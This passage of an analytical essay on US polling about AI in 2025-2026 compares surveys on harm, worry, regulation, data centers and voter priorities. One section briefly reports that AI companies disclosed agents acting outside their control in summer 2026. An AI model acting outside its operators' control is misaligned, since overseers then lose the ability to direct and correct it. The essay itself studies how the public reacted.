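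Other questions show a more recent shift. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% and the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%, so on balance the pessimists gained more from the undecided than from the optimists.

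Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, asks about AI's effect on society and lets people answer that it does equal amounts of harm and good. The share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Comparing only 2025 with 2026 would suggest that the public is turning against AI, but the 2026 share is almost the same as in 2023.

| Question | Earlier results | Latest result |
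|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Gallup: more harm than good to society | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Balara: extremely or very worried about AI | 56% (2023) | 63% (December 2025) |
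| Annenberg Public Policy Center: negative impact on the US | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: too little regulation | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: against local data centers | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

The Annenberg results are especially useful because 1,241 people took part in both waves, so changes in their answers can't come from having drawn a more pessimistic sample the second time. Their views on AI's overall impact and on regulation barely changed, and the small changes are within the margin of error. But opposition to data centers in their own area rose by 12 points in four months, among both Republicans and Democrats, which suggests that opinion can change quickly about something a company might build nearby.

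The correlation between a person's answers about AI's impact in the first and second waves was 0.64, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. This is some evidence that people weren't making up their answers, because people who invent an answer on the spot would not be that consistent four months later. A question about superhuman AI might produce less stable answers, because fewer people have thought about it. Annenberg asked about medical research only in the first wave, so nobody can tell from these surveys whether hopes for cures rose or fell.

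### After the incidents of summer 2026

Starting in July 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had acted outside the companies' control. Pew had finished its survey in June, and Annenberg finished its second wave on 19 July, too early to show much of a reaction. Of the pollsters in the table, only Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the disclosures.

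The share expecting more harm than good barely changed, from 55% in March to 53% in late September, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times. The combined margin of error for the change between the two polls is about 4.8 points, so the true change in the share expecting more harm could be anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 3, and a large jump in pessimism is very unlikely.

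The question is about day-to-day life, though. News of an agent escaping control could make someone more afraid for the future without changing what they expect from AI at work or at home. The question about human survival would have been a better test, but Quinnipiac's report gives no earlier result for it.

Answers on the pace of AI don't suggest a jump either. YouGov found 65% saying "too quickly" at the end of May, and the Associated Press-NORC Center found 64% saying "too fast" in September. The comparison is rough because about 12% gave no answer in the first poll, compared with almost no one in the second. Results also vary without any obvious cause. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in mid-May, about two weeks before the poll that found 65%.

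In September, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points from a year before (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs had already risen from 56% to 70% by March, so the increase in workers' worry can't be attributed to the incidents.

### Why average support for AI can stay positive

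One series of weekly surveys seems to contradict this concern. From 2020 to 2022, Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, asked Americans how much they opposed or supported the development of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average never fell below the midpoint of 4 in 82 weeks, and it was 4.48 in April 2022.

Jones now runs a daily version of the survey. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) covers 8,551 people who answered between April 2024 and May 2026, 11 each day. They came from the Prolific opt-in panel and received 30 cents each. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement with "I support further development of artificial intelligence" fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30.

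Support peaked around April 2025 and has since fallen by about one point a year, faster among younger people. Polls by Gallup and Quinnipiac also show opinion worsening after early 2025. Jones predicts that the average will be very close to zero in December 2026 and negative in 2027.

Jones gives a 95% interval of 0.40 to 0.51 for the last 30 days, which looks too narrow for a sample of only about 330 people. Judging by how widely answers vary elsewhere in the paper, the interval should be about three times as wide, roughly 0.3 to 0.6. Even with the wider interval, the fall from 0.99 is much too large to be due to chance.

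The average response can be positive even when most people are worried. An average can be above the midpoint without most people being in favour. In a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe that Jones cites, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, with the rest neutral or unsure. People can also support something that worries them. In the Wisconsin survey, 61.2% supported research that involves AI and 69.5% thought that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, so at least 30.7% held both views. The questions also cover different things, and someone may want companies to keep developing AI, but more slowly and without building anything superhuman.

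In Jones's daily question, respondents say whether they agree with a favourable statement, which probably also raises the average. People who earn money online may be more comfortable with AI than others.

Jones concludes that the rapid progress since 2024 has "not yet" created a desire to pause AI development. The survey can't show this, because it has no question about a pause. A person who wants a six-month pause followed by further development could agree with the statement.

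### How much voters care

Few Americans consider AI the country's main problem. AI Impacts put the share who named it as the most important political issue in 2023 at under 1%. Gallup (2026) asks about 1,000 adults a month to name the most important problem in their own words. The closest category, "advancement of computers/technology", was under 1% in every month from January to July 2026 except April, when it reached 1%. Someone worried about losing a job to AI may have said "unemployment" instead, but only 1% to 3% named jobs.

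Election polls conducted before the summer's disclosures also found that AI was a low priority. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) found in May 2026 that 1% of 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts chose AI as the top priority for Congress. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of senior congressional staff put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center* (2026) reports that voters most wanted to hear candidates talk about economic issues.

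GZERO Media, by contrast, expected in *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* that AI would become a kitchen-table issue through its effects on prices, jobs and political power. This could be partly right even if almost nobody names AI as a priority. The Los Angeles Times reports that data centers have played a prominent role in major races. Voters who complain about a data center may be thinking of their electricity bill. In late October, though, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

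These results are consistent with 8 in 10 people calling it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. People can rate many goals as very important when asked about each separately, but they can vote for only one candidate. If 1% of voters chose based on AI alone, and split four to one for a candidate who backs a ban instead of evenly, that candidate's lead would grow by 0.6 percentage points, enough to change the result only in a very close race.

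A politician can therefore ignore majority support for a ban with little political risk, at least for now. Because AI is not yet a major issue, few voters have heard a serious campaign against a ban. If it became one, more people would vote on it, but support for a ban might shrink as they heard the opposing arguments and learned which side their party had taken.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In the Associated Press-NORC survey, about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 24% thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, the highest share for any of eight policy areas. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have no reason to switch parties over it, even if they feel strongly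 about it.

Opponents of a ban may find it easier to connect their case to voters' existing concerns, since healthcare ranks near the top. But voters who name healthcare are often thinking of its cost, so a warning about delayed cures might not persuade them.
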